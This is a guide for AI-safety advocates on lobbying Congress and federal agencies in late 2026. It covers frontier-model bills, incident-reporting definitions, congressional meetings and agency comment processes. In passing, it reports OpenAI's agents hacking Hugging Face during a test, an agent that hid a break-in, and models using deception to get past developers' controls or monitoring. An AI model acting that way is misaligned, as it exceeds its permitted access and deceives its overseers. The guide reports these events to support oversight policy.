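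Congress offers a slower alternative. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. WLRN reports that the bill would ask NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, to develop ways of discovering and controlling AI agents, with guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. That work would be related to testing frontier models for deception, though not the same, and a new director couldn't simply drop it. The researcher's evidence could help the sponsors argue for the bill.

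### Making incident reports mandatory

Suppose the request is to make AI companies tell the federal government when their systems cause, or nearly cause, serious harm. California already requires large developers to report critical incidents, but the federal approach is still mostly voluntary, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. A nationwide duty that the next president couldn't remove would need a law, so this request should go to Congress.

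Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the government some power to demand information from industry for national defence. Another administration could try the same approach, but companies might challenge it in court and a later administration could abandon it.

The Super Intelligence Force is also worth approaching. Clayton called incident reporting a central priority in October, according to MeriTalk (2026). The force can only recommend a duty to report, but doing so in its report, due in February 2027, would make it easier for Republicans in Congress to support a bill. Sending it the same evidence would take little extra work.

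#### The three main bills

A group that wants mandatory reporting can try to shape one of the three main bills on frontier models rather than start from nothing.

| Bill | Who would check the models | How the government could stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations that Commerce licenses | Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committee since July; Trahan has outlined a revised version |
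| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary could block a release or issue an emergency halting order | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

The FRONTIER Act's entries on licensing and suspension describe the July version, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Saxena, these developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside review. Companies that break the rules could face civil or criminal penalties.

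LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee and partly to the Science Committee. In September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Instead, Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, published an outline of a revised bill on 19 November. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

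Schiff's office announced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act centers on approval before release, which goes much further than incident reporting. A group that only wants incident reports might find the Act too ambitious, and would take on its opponents by supporting it.

The SAFE AI Act would go further in some ways. Evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. If Congress passed it in June 2027, for example, those measures would begin in December 2028, just after the next presidential election. The emergency halting power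 would take effect almost immediately.

Congress is also the easiest of the three to influence at the moment. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) confirms that the bill would include incident reporting and civil penalties. In it, Representative Don Beyer said that the sponsors were still seeking input on the text from "experts and safety leaders". A group with good wording on incident reports should send it to the sponsors now.

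#### What counts as an incident

Reporting requirements are hard to word well. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident would count only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and involved a system offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

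The Great American AI Act, the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, had a different gap. Its definition of a critical safety incident didn't require actual harm, so it could have captured near misses. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it left out cases where a model uses deception to get past its developer's controls or monitoring. A company that caught its model doing this would have had no duty to report it unless the incident met another part of the definition.

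A useful proposal for mandatory incident reporting has to specify whether accidents during internal tests count, whether harm must have occurred, and whether deception alone is enough. It also needs a deadline, a recipient and a penalty. Without these details, a group could get the reporting requirement it asked for and still not hear about the incidents it cares about most.

#### Who would oppose it

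The new Congress will be friendlier to AI regulation than the old one, but passing it will still be difficult. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so even a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and, with every House member voting, 31 House Republicans.

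The White House has opposed incident reporting before, as part of a larger bill. In February 2026 it told a Utah legislative leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that included safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This is limited evidence about a federal bill today, because the administration was then trying to stop states from regulating AI and hadn't yet seen what Anthropic's Mythos model could do. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in officials' statements and actions after Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

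Much of the industry's opposition concerns preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. People who want strong reporting rules would have gained a federal duty but lost the chance of stronger state ones. Trahan's November outline is better for them because it would preserve state laws that are more protective, but it gives companies less reason to support the bill.

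Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objected to the preemption in the June draft but offered to work with the sponsors. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the sponsors narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act in July, and the group now supports the bill. The office has an interest in presenting its bill as responsive to criticism, but the change in the text shows that outside objections can influence a bill if they arrive before it is introduced.

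AI companies bring their own drafts too. Anthropic circulated one to lawmakers in the autumn. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. A staffer who has a finished draft from a company and a page of principles from a safety group will find the company's draft easier to use.

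### Designing a safeguard that isn't ready

Some requests are not ready to be put into practice. Suppose a group worries that AI systems will soon improve their successors too fast for people to keep control, and wants the government to limit how quickly a developer's models can advance. The group would first have to say how to measure the advance, who would measure it, and what a company must do when it reaches the limit.

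A think tank is a sensible place to work on this. Its researchers can spend months comparing measures, asking companies what data they hold and looking for ways to game the measures. Opponents can criticise the research but can't vote it down or order the researchers to stop.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a good model for this kind of work. It identifies the decisions left open in a blueprint for regulating frontier AI. One proposed requirement would depend on the government's testing centre having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Another question is whether private organisations or the government should assess models. The institute thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier developers. The blueprint also treats liability for severe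 harm as a single principle, without setting a standard that somebody could apply.

Bills in Congress now offer a choice of assessors. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators. A researcher who worked through the costs of each approach in June would have had something useful to give the sponsors of all three bills by December.

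But waiting for a finished design could mean missing the chance to act. The SAFE AI Act would already let CAISSI require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what they put into developing frontier models. CAISSI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Congress can create powers like these and leave much of the technical design to an agency.

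Under that approach, an agency with a small budget and an unsympathetic director could set a limit so loose that it never affects anyone. The group would do better to work with a think tank on the measure while telling congressional staff what powers a workable limit would need. Staff can use a clear account of the choices even before anyone has settled them.

### Executive branch or Congress first

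People who do this work disagree about where to put most of their effort. In 2023, one practitioner had the impression that those engaging policymakers about AI risk had focused on the executive branch and given Congress less attention. The argument for this focus was that the executive branch could act faster, and the argument against it was that the largest changes, such as a new agency or a licensing regime, usually need Congress.

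Events this year support both sides. The administration used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline, created a voluntary testing scheme and got companies to promise audits without a new law. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, by August this Congress had passed only one AI measure, which criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes and other intimate images without consent. Anyone who needed a decision about a particular model in 2026 had little reason to start with a congressional committee.

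Congress can sometimes move quickly, however. It passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to get from a discussion draft to an introduced bill, which is fast for Congress. Passing a bill is harder than introducing one, but a serious AI incident could speed up the later stages too. Proposals that already have sponsors and text would be most likely to benefit.

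The two branches can also build on each other's work. Executive Order 14409 lets developers offer their models for government review, and Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act would make a similar review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and would look at chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as cyber threats. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would weaken the law.

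Agency work can produce evidence for a later bill. A voluntary review that finds serious problems would strengthen the case for a compulsory one. Voluntary review could also weaken that case if companies and officials persuade Congress that it is enough.

The case for giving Congress more attention is stronger now than it was in 2023. Several bills exist, some sponsors want help with their text, and Democrats take over both chambers in January. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, told the Associated Press there was "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) is more cautious, because divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

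Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that Democrats align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March. In that framework, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the White House asks Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these is about losing control of AI systems. A frontier safety provision might pass as part of a larger package on these subjects, but negotiators could also drop it to save the rest.

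It is also unclear which committees will handle AI next year. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. Until they settle this, a group with a proposal for Congress should keep in touch with both the bills' sponsors and the committees that now have the bills.

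## Meeting congressional offices

A typical meeting in Congress is half an hour with a staff member who covers AI along with many other subjects. Meetings are fairly easy to get, though getting an office to act afterwards is much harder. In 2023 staff were keen to talk to anyone who could explain AI, and voters have since given them another reason to listen. Exit polls cited in Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* found that 56% of voters in November's midterms considered the regulation of AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

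### Whom to contact

A member's personal office is a small hierarchy. Orpheus and hath list the main legislative jobs in rough order of influence:

1. The chief of staff runs the office.
2. The legislative director oversees its work on bills.
3. Legislative assistants each cover several subjects, such as technology and defence.
4. Legislative correspondents mostly answer letters from constituents.
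5. Interns and fellows help where needed, and sometimes one of them is the office's AI expert.

The order varies because members run their offices as they like. Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, with a few legislative directors. The best first contact is whoever covers technology, and a short email is enough. Orpheus's email named the sender's organisation, explained in a line or two what it did, and mentioned the response to NTIA that the sender was working on.

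Once a group has a specific proposal, committee staff are usually more useful than staff in a member's personal office. A committee's chair decides which bills get hearings and votes, and the chair's staff prepare both. Committee lawyers, called counsels, also rewrite bills before a vote. A legislative assistant whose boss isn't on the committee may like a proposal but have no way to advance it.

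AI companies brief committees too. OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee in April to discuss models with advanced cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative Garbarino said such meetings helped ensure that Congress was "asking the right questions". A safety group that visits only personal offices leaves it to the companies to suggest those questions to committees.

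Each party has its own committee staff. The majority's staff work for the chair, and the minority's work for the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member on the committee. A bill that needs votes from both parties needs the attention of both staffs.

Personal offices still matter because every bill needs a sponsor and members care about their own voters. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that closed in 2025, and found that offices paid more attention when they heard from constituents. In February 2025 the group brought 14 university teams to Congress to demonstrate AI risks to staff.

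### What happens in the meeting

Orpheus usually opened by introducing the Center for AI Safety, said the topic was global security risks from advanced AI, outlined a few policy ideas and stopped for questions. Staff asked about extinction, deepfakes, and how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Members' concerns are just as varied. At a closed session described in an article on Rep. Min's website, they brought up federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people, AI's energy use, and military AI that might refuse to take lethal action. Someone who comes to discuss loss of control will need to answer briefly on some of these subjects or refer the office to someone who can.

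Offices also want to know who else supports a proposal. Green-Lowe says one of their most common questions was what some other group thought of it, because most offices only want to back bills that have a good chance of passing. A visitor who can accurately say which companies and advocacy groups support or oppose an idea saves the staffer a lot of work.

Two documents are worth preparing. The first is a printed page that explains who the visitors are and what they want. The answer to NTIA was more than 20 pages, far too long for staff. Orpheus began bringing a printed page only halfway through the trip and regretted not starting sooner. The second is draft bill text, which can be short. Orpheus would bring some next time because staff seemed to take people more seriously when they had it.

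The Center for AI Policy wrote a complete model bill, the Responsible AI Act. It published the first version in April 2024 and revised it a year later to appeal to Republicans, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. A complete bill gives staff text to critique and borrow from, but a paragraph that improves an existing bill will now often be more useful.

Visitors should also ask for something the member can do. A British parliamentarian once interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The briefer, who recalls this in García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, has since raised next steps much earlier in the conversation.

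In 2026, PauseAI US, which campaigns for a treaty to halt frontier AI development, had its volunteers ask members of Congress for hearings on extinction risk. Volunteers asked members of the foreign affairs and China committees for a hearing that also covered a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for one that also covered domestic regulation. One volunteer writes in *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* that these requests suited their own representatives poorly, because all of them were Democrats and had little influence on committees that Republicans controlled. Requests to sponsor a bill, write to a company or question a witness would have been better, because members of the minority can still do those things.

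The volunteer also found that meetings went best with two people, one to explain the technology and one to handle policy. This makes sense, since few people can answer hard questions about both.

Orpheus sent everyone the finished response to NTIA and wrote personally to staff who had shown strong interest. A minority of them kept sending questions, introduced colleagues or wanted to work on proposals, and Orpheus thought most of the benefit came from them. The Center for AI Policy tried to meet most of the staff responsible for AI about once a quarter. Regular visits make sense because staffers have many priorities and will forget a single meeting, even a good one.

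### What the meetings have achieved

Three efforts have published figures for their work with Congress. The most recent is ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a global ban on developing superintelligent AI.

| Effort | Contacts | Time and staff | Most concrete result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orpheus, 2023 | 50 to 70 meetings | About two months, one person | About four well-placed staff who cared a lot about extinction risk |
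| Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025 | 406 meetings | Under two years, about six staff on average | Three offices accepted edits to their bills |
| ControlAI in the US, 2025 to 2026 | 18 members and staff from over 90 offices | Five or nine months, about one person | The briefings themselves |

Orpheus met more people per month than ControlAI, although the two counts aren't quite comparable. About 10% of the offices Orpheus visited planned to introduce AI legislation or play a central part in someone else's. Many staff worried about extinction but assumed other people would deal with it. Finding the four or so staff who were well placed to help took dozens of meetings. The account doesn't report any change to a bill.

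The Center for AI Policy did report that offices accepted some of its edits. Green-Lowe gives examples of the kind of edit they accepted, such as giving a safety office more powers or keeping its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed. Congressional offices also invited the group to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. It was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers.

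Green-Lowe wrote this account as an appeal for donations when the group was 30 days from closing. Outsiders can't check the edits, because naming the offices would have broken confidentiality. But the claims are modest and specific, which makes them more believable than a general claim of influence.

The group closed because it ran out of money, which is weak evidence about whether its meetings worked. It had hired too quickly, put some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members early. Donors, who decide whether an advocacy group survives, may also know little about what its meetings achieve. But the closure wasted relationships that had taken two years to build, so anyone starting similar work should consider whether they can afford to continue it.

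ControlAI's US figures are difficult to update. ControlAI has attributed the 18 members and 90 offices to five months' work by about one person, but an assessment co-written by lgonza gives about nine months and 1.2 staff for the same totals. In March 2026, Andrea (2026) of ControlAI also put the number of offices at more than 90, about one in six of those in Congress. By June, ControlAI reported more than 100 briefings for members and staff since mid-2025. It might have briefed only a few more people since March or changed how it counted.

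ControlAI says it has also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. In an earlier count, about 30,000 people in the US and Britain had sent 160,000, or roughly five each. For Britain, lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails led directly to five to ten parliamentarians signing ControlAI's statement. Messages like these probably do more to show an office that voters care than to persuade it by themselves.

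#### The British evidence

The best-known accounts of ControlAI's briefings are about Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers meetings with members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and the later account of 140 briefings covers the same campaign. Torres (2026) offers a one-page meeting guide that draws on "140+ congressional briefings", which appears to mean the British ones.

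Of the 140 briefings, 126 were with parliamentarians themselves. But in Washington, visitors mostly see staff, and a meeting with the member can fall through at the last minute. One of the PauseAI meetings was supposed to be with Representative Veronica Escobar, but she had to vote and could only drop in to say hello.

The assessment lgonza co-wrote compares ControlAI's British campaign with eight others on subjects such as climate change and Europe. By May 2026 ControlAI had signed up 125 parliamentarians in 16 months with about three staff working on Parliament. About half of the parliamentarians it briefed who weren't already supporters later signed. Most of the other campaigns recruited more slowly or with more help, so the assessment rates ControlAI as unusually efficient.

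Both authors disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and that ControlAI commented on the draft. They chose the comparison campaigns themselves, and those campaigns asked politicians for very different commitments. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask took three and a half years but ended with a climate law, while ControlAI has two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered when the authors wrote.

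ControlAI mostly recruited politicians outside the government. AI companies and their allies had at least 530 meetings with British ministers from late 2024 through 2025, while ControlAI had about one. The assessment shows that a small team with no contacts can get lawmakers' signatures quickly in Britain, but not that the same team could change a bill in Washington.

### How to tell whether a meeting worked

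Staff are polite to almost everyone, so a friendly meeting means little. Green-Lowe points out that even an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two with a junior staffer, because the office finds that easier than offending the group. Orpheus also found it hard to judge how meetings had gone, since no staffer would say that a visitor had wasted their time.

What the office does later is better evidence, particularly if it takes some effort or carries some risk. In roughly increasing order of strength, the signs are:

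1. The staffer asks for a second meeting or sends questions.
2. A legislative director or committee counsel joins the conversation.
3. The office introduces the visitors to colleagues.
4. The office shares a draft it hasn't published and asks for comments.
5. The wording of the bill changes.
6. The member does something in public, such as sponsoring a bill or questioning a witness.

Not every meeting has to get far down this list, but a group that has made fifty visits without getting past the first item should change its approach.

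Visitors can improve the test by asking for something the office could refuse. Everyone agrees to keep an issue in mind, but if visitors ask for the staffer's boss to raise a particular question at Thursday's hearing, they can check by Friday whether it happened. It also helps to write down after each meeting who attended, what the visitors asked for and what the staffer agreed to do. If the office is drafting a bill, the visitors should keep the versions from before and after their comments.

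Even a public action by a member may have had a cause other than a group's outreach. Representative Bill Foster spent half an hour at the Center for AI Policy's demonstrations in 2025 and is now helping lead a push for a House committee on AI. Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom the group had endorsed, questioned AI companies in language that echoed its candidate survey. Both might have done the same without the group. Representative Ted Lieu had already signed a statement on extinction risk when ControlAI began its campaign in late 2024, so his agreement after a briefing would have been weak evidence that the briefing persuaded him.

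### Speaking directly about extinction

Advocates disagree about how plainly to talk about extinction and loss of control. Some start with these risks, while others lead with national security, which staff already regard as Congress's business, and mention loss of control later or as one item in a list.

Orpheus took the second approach in 2023 and later regretted it. Staff had seemed more open to talk of extinction than expected. Orpheus thought that people working on AI policy in Washington discouraged frankness far too much, though some of them would probably lose influence if they were completely frank. Orpheus later wrote that advocates no longer needed to put much emphasis on AI's importance to national security, and should instead explain misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They should also explain why the usual Washington answer to a dangerous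 technology, making sure America gets it first, wouldn't solve that problem.

The strongest evidence for speaking frankly about extinction comes from Britain. Staff and members of Parliament warned ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", and more than 100 parliamentarians did. However, the statement also described superintelligence as a threat to national security and called only for binding regulation, whereas in the US ControlAI asks for a global prohibition. The British result shows that politicians will sign a warning about extinction, but it is weak evidence of how many American politicians would support a ban.

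Some members of Congress have also responded well to direct warnings. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing where a former Defense Department official named Beall testified about humans losing control of superintelligent AI. Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems too. Representative Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the hearing had "scared the hell out of" many of the members. Beall's defence background may have made the warning easier to accept, so advocates can combine a frank message with a national security messenger.

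Anthropic's Jack Clark testified at the same hearing. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi praised much of the testimony but complained that Clark kept emphasising lesser concerns and passing up chances to tell members important things. Unlike an independent researcher, a company's witness has commercial reasons to be careful.

The biggest reaction came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. Dozens of lawmakers soon promoted proposals. But they had also just learned that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and within days the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. Coxon's bluntness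 probably helped, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the summer's other events.

The main argument against leading with extinction is that it invites the reply that America would lose to China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said this about emergency AI legislation. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told the PauseAI volunteers that a staffer once asked, "are you the idiots who want China to win?" Leahy answered that a pause by America alone would be dumb and that the countries should negotiate a deal, as rivals did in the Cold War. Anyone who speaks frankly about extinction needs an answer like this ready.

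Narrower proposals also seem to attract wider support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. But Republican Senator Ted Cruz was hoping for progress on Democrat Amy Klobuchar's bill about nuclear and biological threats that AI could make worse.

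A group that talks to congressional offices only about weapons may get a law that leaves out its other concerns. Green-Lowe notes that a December 2024 bill from Mitt Romney and three other senators dealt with AI and weapons of mass destruction but had no provision for misaligned AI. Advocates who fear losing control of AI would have gained little from it.

On balance, visitors should say early in the meeting what worries them most and how sure they are. A real incident such as the Hugging Face breach makes loss of control much easier to picture than a hypothetical superintelligence does. Visitors can be frank about the danger and still ask for something modest, such as a reporting requirement. They should give both parties the same message, because staff talk to each other and will notice any differences.

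### Who will run the committees in 2027

NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Democrats won both chambers, so they will chair the committees in each once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. The Rio Times' *Who Gets the Gavels in the New Congress* (2026) predicts that most House chairs will be the committees' current ranking members. House Democrats still have to elect them, and last time they did so in mid-December.

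| House committee | Why it matters for AI safety | Expected chair |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce | Main committee for the FRONTIER Act | Frank Pallone |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Oversees NIST and CAISSI | Zoe Lofgren |
| Appropriations | Decides how much money CAISSI gets | Rosa DeLauro |
| Oversight and Government Reform | Investigates the executive branch | Robert Garcia |
| Foreign Affairs | Handles foreign policy, including possible talks with China on AI | Gregory Meeks |

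In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Lofgren named AI, quantum technology and fusion as three legislative priorities, but said politicisation could make AI the trickiest. In the Senate, it was still unclear in mid-November who would chair each committee. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Josh Hawley will lose the chair of the subcommittee that has been investigating OpenAI.

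Ted Lieu and Foster, who already take AI risk seriously, will have more influence. Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus, according to *Jeffries Chosen To Lead US House Dems* (Figueroa and Miranda). He and Foster have led the push for a special AI committee that would have subpoena power, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

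The majority normally gets more committee staff, so Democrats will be hiring while some Republican aides lose their jobs. Democratic aides who now work for ranking members may soon work for chairs, and groups that already know them have an advantage. Republican staff are still worth meeting because an AI bill is unlikely to become law without Republican votes.

Many personal offices will also be new. Democrats gained 44 House seats, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*, and newly elected members have to hire entire staffs. Some of their hires will need the same basic introduction to AI that staff wanted in 2023. The bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which House members formed in November, is another good place to look for interested offices.

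Democrats will have more power over hearings than over laws, since their chairs can summon witnesses without the president's approval. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers have said they intend to investigate. The latest entries cover Google's dealings with schools, Nvidia chips in China and the Department of Homeland Security's technology contractors. A group that wants a hearing on loss of control should bring evidence, possible witnesses and questions to the incoming chairs before the chairs settle their plans.

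## Approaching a federal agency

An agency official works within a legal mandate, a budget and a chain of command, and often can't act on even a good proposal that falls outside them, whereas a congressional office can take up almost any subject its member cares about. Agency meetings are therefore narrower than congressional ones and need more preparation. They can also produce results sooner, because an official with the right authority may be able to agree to a proposal without a vote.

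### From finding the office to following up

Laws, executive orders and Federal Register notices usually name the officials responsible for an issue, which helps a visitor find the office with authority over it. Order 14409, for example, gives NIST a say in the benchmark but not in the decision on any particular model, according to IAPS, a think tank. Somebody with ideas about how to measure cyber capabilities could therefore take them to NIST, but a warning about one company's new model would have to reach the NSA. A visitor who picks the wrong office in Congress may still gain a cosponsor for a bill, whereas the wrong office at an agency can usually offer a referral at most.

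**A good time to approach an agency is when it has an open docket or a deadline.** Agencies publish requests for information (RFIs) and proposed rules in the Federal Register and collect the replies in a public file called a docket, usually on Regulations.gov. The Unified Agenda, published twice a year, lists the rules they plan to write. A notice gives a closing date and normally names a contact, who is often one of the people doing the work. A short email asking that person to clarify something in the notice is a good introduction. An agency can ignore comments that arrive after the closing date, whereas Congress reschedules hearings and votes at short notice.

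**It helps to know who decides.** Career officials usually draft the documents and know the technical details, and political appointees decide whether the result fits the administration's policy. The government lists political positions in the Plum Book, but it is simpler to ask, "Who would have to sign off on this?" The career official will want to know how a proposed test works and how much staff time it would take, while the appointee will want to know which of the president's policies it serves. A career official who likes a proposal may be unable to say so, and can't ask an outside group to pressure the boss. Visitors to a congressional member's personal office rarely face this division between career staff and appointees, because everyone there works for the same politician.

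**A memo to an agency should make one request and cite the law, order or mandate that already allows the official to act on it.** A page for a congressional office can leave the legal mechanism open, because Congress can create one. For example, a researcher might want CAISSI to test whether AI agents deceive their developers. The memo could cite the centre's cybersecurity mandate, describe an agent that hid a break-in, and ask the centre to run 50 named tasks on the next unreleased model it receives. It should also estimate the cost, since the centre is small.

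Agencies normally publish the comments they receive. Anyone can also request an agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, which doesn't apply to Congress. The act has exemptions, but they may not protect dangerous details. A researcher who has found that a model gives useful help with a pathogen should ask the agency how to send the evidence before sending any.

In meetings, agency officials tend to listen more and promise less than congressional staff. They may be working on a draft they can't discuss, so their silence is a poor guide to their views. It is more useful to ask what evidence they lack, who else should see the memo, and when the next decision is due. While a rule is open for comment, officials may decline to meet or may record the meeting in the docket. Some of these conversations count as lobbying, and a group may have to disclose them.

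**Follow up.** The visitors should send whatever they promised, which at a technical agency may mean data and working code. They should then compare the agency's next document with their request. This is harder than checking whether a member of Congress asked a question at a hearing, because CAISI could use the researcher's test on every new American model without anyone outside hearing about it.

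### The formal ways in

| Way in | What an outsider provides | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFI | Evidence or views | What the agency later proposes | The agency may propose nothing |
| Comment on a proposed rule | Objections, data, better wording | The text of a binding rule | The agency has already chosen its approach |
| White House regulatory review | A short presentation | A rule's text before the agency publishes it | Officials mostly listen |
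| Advisory committee | A written statement or a nominee | The committee's advice | The government can ignore the advice |
| Research agreement | Expertise for a joint project | How an agency tests AI | It takes lawyers and staff time |
| NIST AI consortium | An organisation's technical staff | Measurement methods and guidance | Its work is hard to see from outside |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | A dataset and tasks | Which tests NIST runs on leading models | It covers selected areas |
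| Super Intelligence Force | Evidence for its report | Recommendations to the president | It has no known procedure for submissions |

#### Commenting on drafts and rules

An agency's document is easiest to improve while the agency is still drafting it. In 2025 NIST published an outline of a standard for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading AI developers, replied in *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) and recommended an appendix with separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI.

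This request is well made because NIST could grant it without rewriting the main text, and anyone can check later whether the standard has such an appendix. The forum also pointed to its own reports on thresholds, capability assessments, mitigations and third-party assessments as a record of existing practice. If NIST drew heavily on them, the companies' practices would become part of a government standard. A safety group that disagreed with those practices could have used the same format to tell NIST which ones to leave out.

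Comments on a proposed rule carry more legal weight than answers to a request for information (RFI). The agency has to respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. A single comment with good data may be harder for the agency to dismiss than a thousand copies of a form letter, which all make the same argument.

These comments needn't be hostile. This year the Federation of American Scientists commented on a proposed rule about federal financial assistance, which matters to researchers who depend on federal grants. *FAS Comment RE: Proposed Rule* begins with what public research money has produced, from the power grid to the foundations of modern AI, and agrees that the system needs renewing. An official who has spent a year on a rule will probably be more willing to keep reading after that opening than after a page of condemnation.

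Many of the decisions that matter most for frontier models never go through this process. A president can sign an executive order without asking for comments, and export controls are generally exempt from the requirement to ask for them. The Commerce Department therefore didn't need a comment period before it took Anthropic's models offline.

#### White House review and advisory committees

An agency normally sends a significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office, before publishing the proposal and again before publishing the final rule. Outsiders can ask for a meeting while the office has the draft, and the office publishes who attended and what they handed over. The reviewers focus heavily on costs and benefits, so visitors should bring numbers. Visitors should also expect to do most of the talking. This review doesn't cover CAISI's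 voluntary tests or the accord that companies signed, because neither is a rule.

Advisory committees give officials recommendations from outside government. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires these committees to have balanced membership, announce their meetings and let the public submit statements, although they can close a meeting to discuss classified material. The most relevant committee now is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, because its risk study for the Super Intelligence Force will cover "model control and accountability". Someone worried about humans losing control of AI should send the council a short written statement while the study is under way.

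Under the same law, officials who ask a group of outsiders for its collective advice, including in an ordinary meeting, may accidentally create an advisory committee. They therefore often ask each person for an individual view, even when a coalition has spent weeks agreeing on a joint one.

#### Working with NIST

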